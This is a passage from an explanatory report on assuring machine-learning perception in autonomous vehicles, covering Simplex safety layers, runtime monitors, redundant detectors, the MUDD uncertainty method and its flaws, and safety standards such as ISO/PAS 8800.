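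The team tested the second link in a driving simulator, with a learned driving system called TransFuser++. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the system's actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle in place. Each design had ten runs per test:

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle near the lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle near the lane: routes completed | Average time for completed routes |
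|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned driving system alone | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 0 | 1 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 | 0 | 7 | 15.1 s |

No design completed a route with the obstacle in the car's lane, because a run ended once emergency braking stopped the car. In a separate test with a different planner, the first link let the car complete 29 of 39 such routes.

Ten simulated runs without a collision rule out only collision rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence. The proof is therefore much better evidence than the simulation, but it holds only if the sensors and brakes work, the lane detector is right, and every obstacle stands still or moves away from the car. A pedestrian who steps off the kerb violates the last assumption. Bansal and colleagues describe crossing traffic as an open problem, so their design does not yet cover one of the main dangers a pedestrian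 detector is meant to prevent.

The assumption about lanes is also questionable. The team calls lane detection independent of obstacle detection because neither output feeds into the other. But both come from the same end-to-end system and the same sensors, so a low sun could make both fail. In that case the new design has no guarantee and is riskier than the old one, though no riskier than the learned system alone. The team acknowledges that certification standards for cars and aircraft forbid a safety layer from using unverifiable learned outputs like these. A manufacturer would have to persuade a certifier to make an exception.

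### What a monitor can check

A monitor needs a condition that it can evaluate while the system is running. A car's monitor can check whether anything is within 23 metres, but not whether the detector has missed a pedestrian, because the car has no correct answer to compare the detector's output with. *Science of Safe AI* identifies this lack of ground truth as the limit of runtime monitoring.

Designers cannot monitor correctness directly, so they monitor signs that a component may be wrong. In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), one monitor compares several perception models and excludes any whose output is inconsistent with the rest. A second monitor looks for unusual scenes and records them for later training, and the car can fall back on a perception program that uses no AI. A pedestrian whom every model misses on an ordinary street would trigger neither monitor, because the models'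 outputs would be consistent and the scene would not look unusual.

The network's own uncertainty is another substitute. *AutoAgent0* (2026) compares several monitors in two simulated encounters. In the first, the car with an uncertainty monitor hit a pedestrian in its lane, as did the unmonitored car, while cars with two more traditional safeguards avoided a collision. In the second, animals crossed the road and the uncertainty monitor never triggered. One of the traditional safeguards, which checks for safe distances, requested braking, but the system kept the original plan because it scored higher, and the car hit the animals. These are only two examples, which the developers of a rival monitor chose to illustrate its strengths. The second does show that a correct warning can fail to prevent a collision if the planner can overrule it.

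A component trained to recognise unfamiliar objects will also miss some of them because, as the National Academies explain, a network learns only the features that its training task requires. For example, if all the training vehicles had wheels, the network may not have learned to represent wheels, and so may classify a vehicle without them as familiar. A detector that checks whether the car is within its intended operating conditions has a similar weakness if it relies on a learned component to recognise fog.

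A system can still act sensibly when a component's output is uncertain. If a car's vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the National Academies suggest that the car slow down and move closer, or turn up its headlights at night. These actions give the car more information and reduce the danger.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* describes a procedure for applying this caution, and is a good example of Serban's second option. The method uses past data to learn which true situations could have produced each output of the perception component. During a drive, the controller acts on the most dangerous situation that could have produced the current output. For example, if the component reports a car 30 metres ahead in fog, and such reports have come from cars between 18 and 40 metres away, the controller assumes the car is 18 metres away.

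The researchers tried this on simulated cruise control in different weather. Of 45 scenarios that had ended in a safety violation, the correction made 33 safe, and the corrected drives took only 2.8% longer on average. These results are impressive for such a mild intervention. The researchers attribute the 12 failures to cases in which the learned set of situations did not fully cover the component's real errors. A second neural network supplies that set, so the method depends on another unverified component.

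### Redundant networks

Majority voting among networks, like voting among separately written programs, is less reliable when the versions fail on the same inputs. Suppose three detectors each miss 1% of pedestrians. If their misses are independent, at least two detectors miss the same pedestrian in about 0.03% of cases. If instead half of each detector's misses come from a cause that affects all three, such as a dark coat at night, the vote misses about 0.51% of pedestrians, roughly half the miss rate of a single detector.

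*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes measuring this loss by redundancy effectiveness, the share of the improvement expected from independent failures that voting actually delivers. In the example, the expected reduction was 0.97 percentage points and voting achieved 0.49, so its effectiveness is about 51%. The measure was designed for programs written by language models, but the same reasoning applies to detectors. A high overall success rate is poor evidence that redundancy helps, since three excellent detectors that all fail on the same inputs would score well together but gain nothing from voting.

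Detectors raise a further difficulty because each one outputs a set of boxes, and two sets can agree about one pedestrian but disagree about another. Researchers are still working out how to measure the reliability of N-version detectors, and *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) offers two new metrics.

A different kind of sensor or algorithm is usually a better backup than another network. Lidar does not need daylight, and a geometric algorithm is not trained on the same photographs. Even then, engineers have to check whether the backup fails independently, because heavy rain can affect a camera and lidar together.

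### MUDD: comparing designs by how uncertainty spreads

Monitors and backups cost money, so an architect needs a way to decide where they would help most. Serban and colleagues designed MUDD (Modeling Uncertainty During Design) to help with this decision. It adds the uncertainty of each ML component to a diagram of the system and calculates how that uncertainty spreads to the rest of the system.

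The calculation uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow points from one quantity to another that it directly influences. Each node has a table of probabilities that depend only on the nodes with arrows into it. In MUDD, each node has two values, "low" and "high" uncertainty.

Serban and colleagues compared two designs for a perception system that performs object detection, depth estimation and semantic segmentation. In the end-to-end design, all three tasks share one base network, so a single node for epistemic uncertainty influences them all. Detection also influences depth estimation, which influences segmentation, which influences the planner. In the component-based design, each task has its own network and its own epistemic node, and all three outputs go directly to the planner. Both designs have a separate stochastic node for each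 task, since random noise may disturb one task and not another.

The team trained networks for both designs on CityScape, a collection of urban street images, and filled in the tables from test images that they had not used for training:

1. They measured epistemic uncertainty with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network, here with a probability of 0.2. They ran the network repeatedly on the same image, took the average output as the prediction, and used the variance between runs as the uncertainty.
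2. They took stochastic uncertainty from the final layer of each task's network.
3. They set the threshold between "low" and "high" at the lowest uncertainty found in any test example that the network got wrong.
4. The probability of high uncertainty was then the share of test examples above the threshold. This includes correct answers with high uncertainty, because the team wanted a safety-critical system to avoid uncertain decisions altogether.
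5. For a component that depends on other nodes, they calculated this share separately for each combination of the other nodes' values.

In the end-to-end design, epistemic uncertainty is high in 0.18 of cases and the detector's stochastic uncertainty in 0.16. The network treats the two as independent, so the detector's own probability of high uncertainty follows from four combinations:

| Epistemic | Stochastic | Probability of this combination | Probability that the detector is then highly uncertain | Product |
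|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 0.82 × 0.84 = 0.689 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | High | 0.82 × 0.16 = 0.131 | 0.64 | 0.084 |
| High | Low | 0.18 × 0.84 = 0.151 | 0.61 | 0.092 |
| High | High | 0.18 × 0.16 = 0.029 | 1 | 0.029 |

The products add up to about 0.205. If the architect knows that stochastic uncertainty is high, for instance because the camera lens is dirty, only the second and fourth rows remain, and the probability becomes 0.82 × 0.64 + 0.18 × 1, or about 0.70. The same kind of calculation propagates the uncertainty to depth estimation, segmentation and the planner.

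In their main scenario, the team set stochastic uncertainty in depth estimation to high and reported that the planner was about 10% less likely to be highly uncertain in the component-based design than in the end-to-end design. They then varied the probability that this random disturbance would make the depth estimate uncertain from 0 to 1. The component-based design did better up to about 0.7, and the end-to-end design did better above that. They concluded that separate components suit a vehicle in a controlled place such as a warehouse, where random disturbances are rare.

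In the thesis, Serban also tested a remedy that adds a second depth estimate from lidar and a voter to combine the two estimates. This reduced the planner's uncertainty in both designs, and more so in the component-based one. However, the result was close to inevitable, because the voter gave the lidar 90% of the weight and Serban, who had no lidar to test, took its figures from other published work.

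### How far to trust MUDD's numbers

Serban and colleagues write the planner's formula as a single product, with one factor for each uncertainty and each perception task. This product gives the probability of one combination of values, but the planner's overall probability is the sum of such products over all combinations. In the detector's table, the same mistake would be to report a single row, such as 0.029, instead of the total, 0.205. The formula also lacks a factor for how segmentation affects the planner.

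The team's software probably did the full sum anyway. Adding up every combination in the published tables gives a probability of about 0.40 for the end-to-end design and 0.31 for the component-based one. That difference fits the reported 10% if the figure means percentage points.

The reversal near 0.7 does not follow from the same tables. The component-based design stays ahead over the whole range if one varies either the chance of a high disturbance in depth estimation or the chance that the disturbance makes the depth estimate uncertain. The end-to-end design overtakes it only if all the epistemic uncertainties rise too. That crossing is then at about 0.85, not below 0.7 as the paper reports. An architect should not choose a design based on these thresholds.

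Much of the 10% advantage also comes from a single entry. The planner in the end-to-end design is highly uncertain 10% of the time when segmentation is fine, whereas the planner in the component-based design is never highly uncertain when all three inputs are fine. If that entry were also zero, the end-to-end figure would fall from 0.40 to 0.33, and the gap would shrink from about 9 points to 2 or 3. The paper gives no margins of error, so readers cannot tell whether a gap of that size is meaningful.

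The inputs raise deeper doubts because variance under dropout can be low even when the network's answer is wrong. It measures how much the answer changes when parts of the network are removed. If the training images contained no wheelchairs, every reduced version of the network may label a wheelchair user as a bicycle, and MUDD would record low uncertainty.

The stochastic figures are also hard to accept as facts about the environment. For depth estimation, stochastic uncertainty is high in 11% of cases in one design and 44% in the other. Noise on the street cannot depend on how engineers arranged the software, so the method must be measuring something about the networks. The threshold is also the lowest uncertainty among the wrong answers, so testing on more images can lower it but never raise it, and a single confident mistake can turn many "low" cases into "high" ones.

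All these numbers come from one collection of street images. The comparison covers one perception system and did not test, on the road or in simulation, whether a highly uncertain planner causes more accidents. Bayesian networks also cannot contain loops, so MUDD cannot represent two components that exchange data, or a planner whose braking changes what the camera records next.

MUDD is more convincing as a way to organise a discussion. Serban shows how the diagram can help an architect think through a change, even without probabilities. If depth estimation turns out to be too sensitive to noise, engineers can replace it in the component-based design without touching the other networks. In the end-to-end design, they would have to retrain the shared network, which might make detection worse. System and safety engineers can follow this reasoning without knowing how the networks work inside,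 and the reasoning does not depend on whether a table entry should be 0 or 0.1.

### What assurance guidance asks for

Standards bodies and regulators do not demand a full proof of a learned component. The National Academies conclude that engineers have to verify such components by testing, because formal methods cover too few properties and do not scale to large networks. Developers can then present the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that supports every safety claim with evidence and reasoning. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, takes this approach.

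Several of the National Academies' recommendations are meant to make that evidence less likely to mislead. The team that verifies a component should be separate from the team that builds it and should collect its own data. If several teams write the requirements independently and largely agree, that is some evidence that the requirements are right. Testers should change the backgrounds of images, for instance by removing the snow behind a bear, to see whether the component relies on them as a shortcut. Developers should plot accuracy against the amount of training data to see whether collecting more is likely to help.

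The National Academies find that current ML components fall short of safety-critical standards because training discounts rare events and nobody can guarantee consistent performance in all operating conditions. They want components redesigned to maintain verified levels of accuracy throughout those conditions. That goal is demanding, but it leaves open who decides what counts as an accurate answer.

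The surrounding system also determines what engineers should test. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 testable qualities of an ML component, to help its developers and the system's designers agree on what it must do. A detector that finds every pedestrian but takes two seconds per image would pass an accuracy test but be too slow to use in a car. When the researchers asked 22 practitioners what they test or should test, accuracy was by far the most common answer, and most other qualities came up only once or twice. The paper also treats a monitoring component as a standard part of any system that uses ML.

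In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a provisional document that can later become a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 supplements ISO 26262, whose testing and verification methods fit learned components poorly. Manufacturers have to argue, with evidence, that the weaknesses of an AI component do not create an unreasonable risk in the vehicle as a whole. A car with a fallible detector and a good fallback could in principle meet that requirement.

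European aviation guidance takes a similar approach. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency uses the term "learning assurance" for a planned process that covers the data, the training and the checks on the finished model. Its 2024 concept paper addresses systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves more autonomous ones for later. According to *GURU* (2026), the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE were still jointly developing a more detailed process standard in November 2026. The concept paper and the standard both place learned components within a process that includes independent verification.

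Nuclear regulators are more cautious. *GURU* reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects physics-based models in roles that matter for safety, which would limit learned components to the kind of work that Serban's first option allows.
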